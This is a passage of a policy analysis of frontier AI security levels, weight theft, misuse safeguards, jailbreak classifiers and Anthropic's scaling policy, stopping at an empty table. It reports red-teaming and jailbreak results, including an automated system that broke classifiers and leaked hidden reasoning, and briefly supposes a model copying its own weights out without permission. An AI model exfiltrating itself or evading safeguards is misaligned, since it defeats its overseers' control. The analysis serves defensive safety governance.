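This argument has a weakness, because the thief and the eventual user may be different people. A crime syndicate with no interest in biology could steal a model and sell copies. An activist could publish it, and a group with no hacking skills could then download it. The Meta language model that spread online in 2023 shows how quickly a private copy can become public. A security level based only on the hacking skills of would-be terrorists is too low if more capable thieves might pass the model on.

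States have more reason to steal a model that automates AI research. An attacker with enough computing power could use it to build more models with many other dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind warns that this could be catastrophic if nobody has an effective defence against rapidly improving AI in an attacker's hands. A small terrorist group without many chips would gain much less. That is the main reason both Google DeepMind and Anthropic recommend about SL4 for automated research, although Anthropic also recommends it for novel weapons.

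Google DeepMind recommends only SL3 for a model that merely accelerates research. It expects the acceleration to come from models working together within a company's systems, so a thief who took only the weights would miss part of the benefit. This argument is reasonable for a company whose tools and procedures are hard to copy, but it becomes less convincing as models get better at building such tools themselves.

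The harm from theft also depends on whether society can adapt. Google DeepMind recommends SL2+ for a model that is good at hacking because defenders could use AI to protect their systems, though it accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model. It expects manipulation to do harm more slowly and thinks people could build social defences against it. It is less optimistic about weapons, since defences against some of them are difficult to build.

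Astra shows both the strength and the limits of the argument about hacking. OpenAI reported that the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Defenders could use the same model to find and fix such flaws, but they need access to it and time to install the fixes. OpenAI gave the advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first and planned to expand access for defenders later. Someone who stole the weights could use those abilities without waiting for OpenAI to grant access. Strong security may therefore matter most in the first months, before defenders have caught up, but the security level Google DeepMind gives a capability doesn't change over time.

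Theft also matters less if people can already get the same help without it. If another company has released a similar model with weak safeguards, securing one more model achieves little. The same is true if the developer's own product is easy to jailbreak, at least for attackers who don't mind leaving traces on its servers. Anthropic therefore applies the same standard to misuse and theft. A developer should be able to argue strongly that neither using the product nor stealing the weights will make the relevant attackers significantly more likely to cause catastrophe.

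Stronger security also slows research. Google DeepMind cites "innovation costs" in explaining nearly all its levels but gives no figures. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought great cost and delay to frontier research. It estimated that monitoring its models used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. That figure doesn't include protecting weights, but it shows that safeguards can use a substantial share of a company's computing power.

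### The match as a calculation

A developer can combine these considerations to choose a security level. For each level, the developer estimates the chance that each attacker steals the model within a year, multiplies it by the additional harm that attacker could do with the weights, and adds the results for all attackers. The developer then chooses the lowest level at which the total stays within the risk it is willing to tolerate.

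In symbols, let *pᵢ*(*s*) be the chance that attacker *i* succeeds against level *s*, *hᵢ* the additional harm that would follow, and *T* the tolerated risk. The rule selects the lowest *s* for which

Σ *pᵢ*(*s*) × *hᵢ* ≤ *T*.

Suppose there are three possible thieves: a terrorist group, a crime syndicate and a leading state. One model helps novices make weapons, and another automates AI research. All the numbers in this example are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

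| Attacker | Harm with the weapons model | Harm with the research model |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist group | 1,000 | 10 |
| Crime syndicate | 100 | 100 |
| Leading state | 10 | 1,000 |

The state gains little from the weapons model because it already has its own experts, and the terrorists gain little from the research model because they lack the chips to use it. The next table gives invented probabilities of theft for each level and the resulting expected harm.

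| Level | Terrorist group | Crime syndicate | Leading state | Expected harm, weapons model | Expected harm, research model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 10% | 50% | 95% | 159.5 | 1,001 |
| SL2 | 2% | 20% | 80% | 48 | 820 |
| SL3 | 0.5% | 4% | 50% | 14 | 504 |
| SL4 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 3 | 101 |
| SL5 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.3 | 10 |

At SL3, for example, the expected harm from the weapons model is 0.005 × 1,000 + 0.04 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 + 4 + 5 = 14. If the developer tolerates 15 units, it needs SL3 for the weapons model and SL5 for the research model. If it tolerates 150, it needs only SL2 and SL4, respectively.

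The more tolerant result happens to resemble Google DeepMind's recommendations. Two people can agree about every attacker and danger and still choose different levels because they tolerate different amounts of risk. If a framework gives a level without the amount of risk tolerated, outsiders who disagree with the level cannot tell whether they disagree about the attackers and dangers or about how much risk to accept.

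Resale can also change the security level a developer needs. Suppose the syndicate would sell the weapons model to terrorists, so that its theft causes 1,000 units of harm instead of 100. The expected harm rises from 48 to 228 at SL2 and from 14 to 50 at SL3. A developer that tolerates 150 units now needs SL3 instead of SL2. One that tolerates 15 needs SL4, where the expected harm is 12.

Adaptation can lower the security level a model needs. If better defences cut the harm from every theft by 70 percent, the original weapons model would cause an expected 14.4 units of harm at SL2, and a developer that tolerates 15 could move down from SL3 to SL2. The developer would need good evidence for such a large reduction, since it would be relying on defences that others have to build.

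Under this rule, the burden of security is only a reason to choose the lowest level that qualifies. A developer could instead raise the level for as long as the reduction in expected harm is worth more than the lost research. Moving from SL3 to SL4 prevents 11 units of expected harm for the weapons model and about 403 for the research model. If the move would lose 50 units' worth of research, it is worthwhile only for the research model. With this method, the developer doesn't have to choose a tolerated risk but does have to put a value on lost research, and a company has an incentive to set that value high.

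The model could also copy its own weights out without permission. Google DeepMind expects its security measures to help against this and uses RAND's levels here too, although it acknowledges that RAND did not design them for this purpose. The model would be a fourth attacker in the calculation. Its chance of success would be especially hard to estimate, because it may already have access to the company's systems and its abilities would change with each generation.

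No framework includes a calculation like this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it tolerates. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition.

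Stelling and colleagues argue that each capability threshold should be paired with a threshold for how effective the safeguards must be, and that a risk model should justify the pairing. Some frameworks do include numbers, such as xAI's requirement that a model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions in a test before release. But that test measures misuse through the product, not the chance that the weights are stolen.

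Developers can fairly object that nobody has reliable data on how often states steal model weights, and that a precise figure based on guesses could give false confidence. RAND's own success rates are rough expert judgements about single steps in an attack. But a developer that picks a security level is making these estimates implicitly. Publishing ranges would let others see which assumption matters most, as the resale assumption does in the example.

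### Insiders and ASL-3

Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders from the scope of ASL-3 took effect on 14 May 2025, days before the company first applied the standard. The exclusion covered anyone who had access to systems that process the weights or could request such access. Other employees remained in scope, since the list of attackers that METR quotes still includes "internal employees", along with organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods.

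The best argument for the change is that a standard covering most outside attackers could still prevent much of the danger. The company had adopted ASL-3 because of a model that might help novices build weapons, and it most wanted to stop criminals and terrorists, who seldom have a skilled accomplice inside an AI company. Stopping insiders also disrupts research more than most other security measures do.

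Critics object that the exclusion also weakens protection against outsiders, because many attackers can break into an employee's computer or steal a login. A system that cannot stop the employee may not stop an attacker using that employee's access either.

Some critics also inferred from the timing that Anthropic could not meet the original standard and changed it so that it could claim compliance. The timing makes that plausible but doesn't prove it, since a company reviewing its safeguards before a launch might also discover that it had promised more than it intended. In either case, Anthropic made the standard easier to meet just before it took effect, and an outsider who saw only that Anthropic had met ASL-3 would not have known about the change.

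Continuing with the invented numbers, suppose that at SL3 a sophisticated insider has a 3 percent chance of stealing the weapons model and would then cause 1,000 units of harm, perhaps by selling it. This raises the expected harm by 30 units, to 44. If the developer leaves the insider out of the calculation, the total falls to 14, which is within a tolerance of 15, even though the danger hasn't changed.

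The exclusion matters more for models that accelerate research. The 2025 policy required the same ASL-3 security for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. States are among the most likely to steal such a model, and RAND considered them likely to succeed at bribing staff of a poorly protected company. The policy also excluded states that targeted Anthropic specifically, so it left out both the attackers most interested in the model and bribery, one of their best methods.

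Anthropic's later advice to the industry is much stricter. For automated research, it recommends controls that would prevent even malicious insiders with the highest level of access from gaining significant help in causing a catastrophe. These controls should apply to everyone, including the chief executive. But in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's own ASL-3 protection still did not cover sophisticated insiders.

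### Whether Google DeepMind has committed to SL4

Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for a model that can automate the work of any of its AI research teams, but emphasises that "the frontier AI field as a whole" must adopt that level. The company argues that its security recommendations do little for society unless every developer follows them. If a state can steal an equally capable model from a competitor, securing Google's copy does not prevent that state from getting the capability.

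The argument is partly right. Suppose four developers have equally dangerous models and a state has a 50 percent chance of stealing each one, independently of the others. The chance that it gets at least one is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent. If one developer reduces its own risk to 10 percent, the chance falls only to about 89 percent. If all four do so, it falls to about 34 percent. The benefit of acting alone may be even smaller in practice, because the state can turn to an easier target when it meets strong defences.

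The calculation is different for a developer that is ahead. If only one company has the model, reducing its risk from 50 to 10 percent reduces the total risk by the same amount. Until competitors catch up, the security of the first company to cross a threshold largely determines whether the capability spreads. Google DeepMind's argument is therefore a good reason to coordinate, but it gives the leader little reason to wait for others.

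Google DeepMind may settle for security that matches what others give to similar models, so SL4 is not a binding commitment. Competitors that all stayed at SL3 could each cite the others as justification. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure risk against their competitors, standards can weaken across the industry.

It is also unclear whether SL4 was ever a commitment. When Google DeepMind (2025) first assigned a security level to each threshold in February 2025, it described the levels as the minimum that the field should apply. The September 2025 version already contained the sentence about the field as a whole. The recommendation still has some value because it records what the company considers appropriate for such a model, and people can ask why its protection falls short. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* concludes that the framework still relies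 on the company's internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

Anthropic would set security according to the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies or states that had joined such a regime would not count as threats to one another's weights. An agreement would therefore remove attackers from the calculation, and a lower security level might be enough. For Google DeepMind, by contrast, coordination is what makes a high level worthwhile.

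Anthropic recommends security strong enough that stealing a model would not significantly help even teams backed by the most powerful states, and it expects roughly SL4 to achieve this. That expectation is in tension with the goal, because RAND designed SL4 to stop a standard operation by a leading state and SL5 to stop its top-priority efforts. A state would have good reason to give top priority to stealing a model that could automate AI research. In 2025, Anthropic described protection against states as the minimum for a dramatic acceleration and expected that it might need a higher standard, which fits the goal better.

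### Levels for each stage of faster research

Some AI safety researchers outside the companies propose tying security to how much AI speeds up a developer's own staff. One proposal calls for SL5 by the time AI is as useful to a company as having its employees work ten times faster. Its supporters estimate that this would only about triple the overall pace of progress, because research also depends on computing power. They think anything below SL5 would be very inadequate at that stage.

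The thresholds are easier to compare when expressed as a pace of progress. Google DeepMind recommends SL3 when progress is substantially faster than in the past, without saying how much faster. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 when the pace has doubled, and the outside proposal calls for SL5 when the pace has tripled. Google DeepMind never recommends more than SL4, even for full automation of its research teams.

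The case for SL5 depends more on how theft would affect the race between developers than on what a thief would do with one model. A company with a secure lead can give up some of it to do safety work. If a competitor can steal each new model at once, the company loses its lead whenever it slows down. Theft could therefore cause great harm even if the thief never meant to use the model for an attack.

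Supporters know that SL5 would slow a company down and that few would adopt it alone. They don't think developers need it yet but, like the SL5 Task Force, they want companies to prepare early so that they have the option. Because AI may soon do much of the security work, companies could begin with the parts that AI will not speed up much. Supporters also ask each company to state the level it would consider appropriate if it had no competitors. A gap between that level and the company's actual protection would show how much security it gives up because of competition.

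A sceptic with experience of formal security work doubts that SL5 is achievable at all. The proposal's supporters would count it as successful if a top-priority theft attempt by a state like China had an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing over two years, which means a chance of theft of roughly 5 to 11 percent a year. The sceptic argues that nobody can protect a file in regular use against such an effort for that long, and that RAND's measures leave out many standard espionage techniques. The sceptic also expects that companies would refuse the strict isolation and supply-chain rules, then adopt weaker substitutes and call them equivalent.

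Some of RAND's own experts shared this doubt, but better security is useful even if it isn't nearly certain to prevent theft. In the invented example, reducing a state's chance of theft from 50 to 20 percent would cut the expected harm from the research model by about 300 units. Delaying theft also helps, because when progress is three times as fast as usual, a model stolen after 18 months will be far behind the newest one. However, a thief with lasting access could take each new model as it appears.

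If the sceptic is right, no security level would bring the expected harm from such a model within a strict tolerance. A developer applying the rule would then have to accept more risk, reduce the harm that a theft could do, or not train the model.

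## Safeguards on use and how they combine with security

Protecting the weights doesn't prevent a customer from getting dangerous help by asking the model for it. Anthropic's safety levels therefore also include a deployment standard, which covers people who use a model through the developer's systems or a partner's. Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 deployment standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help novices make weapons.

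### What the deployment standard requires

Anthropic's 2025 policy lists seven criteria for meeting the standard, which requires it to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability. Anthropic must map the ways someone could cause a catastrophe with the model and build several layers of defence. It must show through red-teaming, in which testers attack the system, that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to consistently get the model's help in causing one. It must fix new weaknesses promptly and decide in advance what evidence would show that the risk is acceptable. The last two criteria cover trusted users who get a version with fewer safeguards and partner companies that run the model on their own systems.

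Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that the company did not define "robust" with a number because it could not measure the risk well enough. The company interpreted the standard as requiring it to find the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles on them. It rejected a stricter reading that would have required perfect safeguards or covered even unlikely paths. This is reasonable, since no filter is perfect, but the protection then depends heavily on which paths the company considers likely.

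Anthropic focused on a person without expertise who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. A trick that works once, on one question, would not help this person much, so they need what Anthropic calls a highly effective universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most questions in a field without making the answers much worse.

### The layers of defence

Anthropic already trained its models to refuse dangerous requests under the lower standard, ASL-2. ASL-3 adds four layers.

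**Access controls** determine which safeguards apply to which users. Most users get all of them. An organisation whose legitimate work the filters would block can apply for an exemption, and Anthropic manually checks its legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security. Outside firms also search for leaked access keys, especially those of exempt organisations, which a thief could use to avoid the filters.

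Classifiers are separate AI models that check requests and answers in real time and can stop an answer before the user gets all of it. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from written rules. The rules allow help with chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. The first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype refused too many harmless requests, but an updated one increased refusals by only 0.38 percent.

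**Later review** can use slower and more expensive methods because no customer is waiting for the result. In its 2024 plan, Anthropic suggested having a cheap model scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model. Since June 2026, Claude has also assessed many conversations right after answering. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that on Claude Fable 5 these assessments caught 78 percent of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. The false-positive rate was 1 percent.

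When harmful conversations are rare, even a 1 percent false positive rate means that most flags are wrong. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and that the 1 percent rate applies to all the harmless ones. In a million conversations, the system would correctly flag 78 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. It can narrow down what investigators review, but it is not accurate enough to close accounts on its own. Anthropic uses it only to flag conversations and leaves blocking to other safeguards.

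Attackers can also split an operation into requests that each look harmless. In November 2026 Anthropic began offering large customers a system that looks for patterns across many requests. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, the customer stores the conversations and its own security team reviews any that the system flags. Anthropic receives data about the alerts but cannot read the conversations. This arrangement protects confidential work and should help a company catch a misbehaving employee or AI agent, but it is a weaker check when the customer's management is involved in the misuse.

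**Rapid response** covers what happens after someone finds a jailbreak. Anthropic pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks in its CBRN safeguards, and hires firms to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. It can often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days, but more fundamental weaknesses may take weeks or months to fix.

To test this process, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming and split them by date. It had language models write variations on the attacks in the older half, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on the newer half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took one or two hours, although deploying it could take days. On one set of advanced biology questions, the share of requests wrongly blocked rose from 17.9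 to 21.5 percent.

Anthropic expected that people could find a highly effective universal jailbreak online on at most one day in every five to ten. Such limited access would repeatedly interrupt someone who needed months of advice, but someone who needed only a plan might get it in a single day. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was weaker against brief help. This weakness matters because Opus 4 without safeguards had greatly improved participants' weapons plans in a trial that lasted at most two days.

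### How well the classifiers withstand attack

When Anthropic applied the standard in 2025, its main evidence came from two rounds of human red-teaming on earlier classifiers. In the first, 405 invited testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours. The second was a public challenge to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. A grader compared the answers with details that an unguarded model typically gave. Of 339 participants, four answered all eight questions. They took 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that one of the four winning teams used a fully universal jailbreak, one used a borderline case, and two used several separate jailbreaks.

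Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks make a model less useful. Averaged over the eight questions, the jailbroken answers scored 4.8 and an unguarded model's answers scored 7.0. The difference probably exaggerates the loss of usefulness, because participants moved on once they had a passing score, as Anthropic acknowledged. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored higher.

Anthropic released smaller classifiers than the ones people had attacked and set them to block fewer harmless requests, so it tested the new version automatically. It produced 10,000 examples from 25 harmful biology questions and a range of known jailbreak methods, and the classifiers blocked 99.7 percent of them. They also blocked 98.3 percent of successful attacks collected in an earlier bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. An earlier system that had withstood thousands of hours of human attack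 blocked 93.1 percent. These results are good evidence that the new version could stop known attacks but weaker evidence that it could stop new ones.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later filter design that reduced the extra computation more than 40-fold compared with another design in the same study. In 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a universal jailbreak that worked on all the CBRN questions. Anthropic has also given American and British government testers direct access to the classifiers' scores, so they could see how close an attack came to succeeding and improve it.

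Companies differ widely in how well they safeguard their models against misuse. In August 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported many universal jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but none in Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the two models with jailbreaks, expert-guided attacks found roughly ten times as many as random search, so a count of zero depends partly on the attackers' skill. A company can also fix one area and neglect others. Expert-guided attacks found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four areas.

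Automated attacks have since raised the standard for a convincing test. On 19 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its goal of building a red-teaming method that could outperform the hundreds of people in its bug bounty. It compared an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September, using the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied with it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months.

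Anthropic published more detail in November. According to a news report from China, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), human testers in one of the bounties spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anvil, the automated system built on Claude, also broke the safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model in a cybersecurity test, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours for each. In a third test, it found a leak of the model's hidden reasoning after 435 requests, compared with about 102,200 for human experts.

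Hours of human effort are thus no longer a good measure of how secure a filter is. Anthropic relied on them in 2025 to argue that jailbreaks were hard to find, but an attacker with an automated system like Anvil might need only a day or two. The attacker would still have to build the system, recognise good answers, and send many suspicious requests without losing the account. The October comparison also scored each question separately, so it doesn't show how often Anvil found one technique that worked on all of them. Anthropic benefits from finding these weaknesses first if it can fix them as fast as Anvil finds them.

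In its public safety roadmap, Anthropic commits to protections at least as rigorous as those it has today, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". The company now promises effort more than results, and a developer can keep such a promise even if its safeguards become less effective.

### Why each half needs the other

An attacker can get a model's help through the product or from a stolen copy. Suppose each route has an independent 20 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36 percent. If better classifiers cut the risk through the product to 1 percent, the total falls only to about 21 percent. Cutting only the risk from theft to 1 percent, through better security, would have the same effect. If both risks fall to 1 percent, the total is about 2 percent.

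In practice, safeguards and security are not independent, because attackers choose the easier route. A developer that spends everything on one may therefore gain even less than the calculation suggests.

Two of the seven ways that Anthropic thought someone might get around its ASL-3 safeguards involve stealing the model's weights. The person who wants the weapon could steal them, or someone else could steal them and share a version without safeguards. Anthropic considered the second unlikely, partly because the thief would have to spread the model without the company noticing and shutting it down. That may be too optimistic, because many people might have downloaded the file by the time Anthropic asked a website to remove it. Anthropic's case that the product is safe therefore depends partly on the company's security, even though the deployment standard does not require protecting the weights.

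### Why a developer can set them separately

A threat can still depend much more on safeguards than on security, or the reverse. The danger that AI will help novices make weapons comes from the large number of people who might try. Almost anyone can open an account, including the many people who could not steal well-guarded model weights. Product safeguards therefore reduce this danger more than security does, and security mainly serves to prevent a leak that would make those safeguards irrelevant.

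A state that wants faster AI research would gain more from having the weights than from being a customer. As a customer, it would get a limited number of answers, and the developer could watch its activity and close the account. With the weights, it could retrain the model and run as many copies as its chips allowed. Classifiers would also struggle to block its requests as a customer, because legitimate customers routinely ask for similar help with AI research.

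Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, could not easily reflect this difference because each safety level referred to a class of models. An "ASL-3 model" was one that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or had some ability to act autonomously, and every model in the class needed the same measures for storage and use. In October 2024 Anthropic began using capability thresholds to describe what a model could do and "ASL standard" to mean a set of safeguards. It could then choose the security and deployment standards separately for each threshold.

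In the 2025 version, for example, the threshold for helping novices make weapons required both ASL-3 standards, while the one for automating an entry-level researcher's work required only the security standard. Separating the standards avoids unnecessary filters, but "ASL-3" no longer shows what a model can do, or whether the label refers to security, use or both.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind separate safeguards on use from security in other ways. OpenAI requires safeguards on use either before release or already during development, depending on the severity of the threshold. METR quotes OpenAI as defining High capabilities as ones that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and Critical capabilities as ones that create a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". For Google DeepMind, the timing depends mainly on the kind of capability, and only a model that speeds up AI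 research needs these safeguards even before outsiders can use it.

If only a developer's own staff used a model with extreme hacking skills, Google DeepMind's framework would require security but no additional safeguards on use. OpenAI's would require both if the skills were Critical, as Astra's were. OpenAI's rule is safer here, because a model used only by staff can still cause damage if it acts without permission.

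None of the three sets a measurable pass mark for the safeguards. Anthropic explained in a footnote that the right mark for red-teaming depends on how well it can monitor use and how quickly it can respond to jailbreaks. That is true, but the company could still have published a combined target, such as the longest time a serious jailbreak may remain available.

### Giving vetted users more

Cybersecurity is an especially hard area for filters, because defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 again in July 2026 after a temporary withdrawal, it explained how its classifiers treat different uses. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

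| Category | Examples | Treatment on the public model |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing working attacks, finding flaws that other available models can't | Block until Anthropic can reliably limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a safety margin |
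| Benign | Writing secure code, fixing known flaws | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Much of the daily work of security professionals falls in the high-risk category. A classifier usually cannot determine from a request whether the network's owner has given permission. Without knowing who is asking, Anthropic would have to either refuse these professionals or help criminals too.

One solution is tiered access, which Anthropic used in April 2026 when it withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public and gave it to selected organisations to find and fix flaws in important software. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reported about 50 major partners. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. According to HotHardware,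 some volunteer developers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up with the flaw reports.

In October, Anthropic merged this project with another access programme and created three tiers. The Defense tier covers work such as responding to attacks and analysing malicious software, and individual researchers can apply if they have a record of reporting flaws. The Red Team tier adds authorised attacks on an organisation's systems and accepts only organisations. The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight controls. CNA reports that Anthropic vets its members together with the US government.

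Vetting determines who receives access, but it cannot guarantee that nobody else will use it. For example, the contractors who obtained a key to Mythos Preview could use a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public. Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to show that vetting, monitoring and other controls on trusted users provided as much assurance as the safeguards they replaced. This is hard to show when those safeguards would have blocked the dangerous answer entirely.

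Anthropic proposes rating jailbreaks that get past the cyber filters from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The rating measures marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do. A jailbreak that helped a model discover Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, would have scored high in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw. It would now score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

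### What happens when a developer releases the weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up both security and safeguards on use, because anyone can then do what a thief could. Removing the model's trained refusals can be very cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites a case in which researchers removed the safety training from a large Llama 2 model for less than $200 in computing costs.

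A test of the original model is therefore a poor guide to what people will end up using. They can retrain it, combine it with other models or connect it to tools, and the developer may never know. A company that lets customers retrain a private model through its own service can face a similar problem, but Toh and Jain note that it can detect abuse and withdraw access.

Most frameworks do not ban open release outright. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its 2025 policy that it might be "difficult or impossible" to pass the ASL-3 red-teaming tests if it released the weights, or if untrusted users could retrain the model without supervision. In practice, this nearly rules out open release for any model that needs the ASL-3 deployment standard. Meta, which has released many models openly, limits a model in its High tier to a core research team. Google DeepMind is more permissive and may decide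 that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks.

Open models have real benefits, since people can run them privately, adapt them to neglected languages and study them without a company's permission. Toh and Jain would keep these benefits for less capable models, have regulators decide who may use stronger ones, and never make the most capable available for download. One of their conditions for broad access is evidence that a model's safeguards survive deliberate attempts to train them away. If the safeguards don't survive, the developer has to judge the release by what the model can do without them, and it cannot recall the weights if that judgement proves wrong.

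## What happens when the safeguards are not ready

A model can cross a threshold before its developer has the protection that the threshold calls for. The developer can then delay the next round of training, limit its own staff's use of the model, delay release, or go ahead and accept the extra risk. It can combine some of these options. Delaying training is the surest protection against theft, because nobody can steal a model that doesn't exist yet, but the developer must decide to delay before it can test the model.

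### Who decides, and on what documents

Under Anthropic's current policy, its experts draft a Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do with its models. The report must cover each model's abilities, its safeguards, the risk that remains despite them, and whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also covers the review done before staff may use a model, and includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

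The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision after the executives have made it. They must approve the report only if marginal risk plays a major role, meaning that Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because other developers' models pose much of the danger anyway. Anthropic must then also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Requiring a second opinion here is sensible, since executives under competitive pressure will find the marginal-risk argument attractive. But the Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, and so has a large say in whether the argument played a major role.

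Risk Reports appear every three to six months, and many decisions are made between them. If Anthropic starts using a riskier model internally between reports, the next one has to explain how Anthropic reached that decision, but it comes too late to prevent it. Outside review can also come late. The policy requires it when a report covers a "highly capable" model and withholds important information from the public, or when the Trust asks for it. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment, so their comments may arrive after the board has seen the report.

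Much depends on the Trust's independence. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the Trust can appoint four of the seven directors, while the founders effectively control the other three. But the seven founders could dissolve the Trust if they all agreed and a majority of voting shareholders supported them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could unite against the trustees in a dispute over delaying a model for more tests. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion. The people who could dissolve the Trust would therefore lose money if a long delay hurt the share price.

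### Anthropic's rule before 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic allowed itself to deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds for the ASL-2 safeguards to suffice, or if it had crossed a threshold and the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. If a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards and the company could not provide them at once, the policy called for prompt interim measures. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection.

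That commitment always had an exception, which Anthropic later widened. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis by Williams and Freund of the AI governance institute GovAI, traces the change. In 2023, Anthropic would have loosened its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have urged the US government to act. Even the old rule therefore depended on what competitors did, though readers could learn this only from the exception.

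### What version 3 changed

Version 3 removed the general promise to stop. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it lists roughly SL4 for novel biological weapons as a recommendation to the industry, not as a company plan. Anthropic wrote that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

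Williams and Freund explain that this changes the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict requirements and could relax them if competitors were careless. Now it starts with weaker requirements and tightens them if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. Both approaches could lead to the same safeguards if every company had full information about the others, but companies know little about one another's unreleased models, so the starting point often determines which safeguards result.

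The plan for automated AI research is an example of what replaced the duty to stop. Once Anthropic finds that it has met this threshold, it will carry out ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for threats, and systematically test its models' alignment. It will also report the results and submit the reports to outside review. These measures are useful, but the company may continue training while it works on them. Williams and Freund add that it's unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to carry out its plans.

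Anthropic also maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it does not consider binding. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in February the company set a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build an automated red-teaming method, with only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Anthropic recorded the goal as completed on 6 October, and the method outperformed its bug bounties. This suggests that a public deadline can motivate staff, though Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result.

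Later revisions were smaller. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it may pause in any circumstances it considers appropriate, and gave the Trust the power to approve outside reviewers. In July, it stopped guaranteeing all staff with regular clearance access to the fully unredacted Risk Reports, and now guarantees access for at least 200 employees. Anthropic wanted to protect sensitive information as the company grew, but the change also leaves fewer people able to notice when a public version omits something important.

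### When Anthropic still has to delay

Appendix A of the policy describes three situations in which Anthropic has obligations because of what its competitors are doing. A "highly capable" model here is one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What has to be true | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
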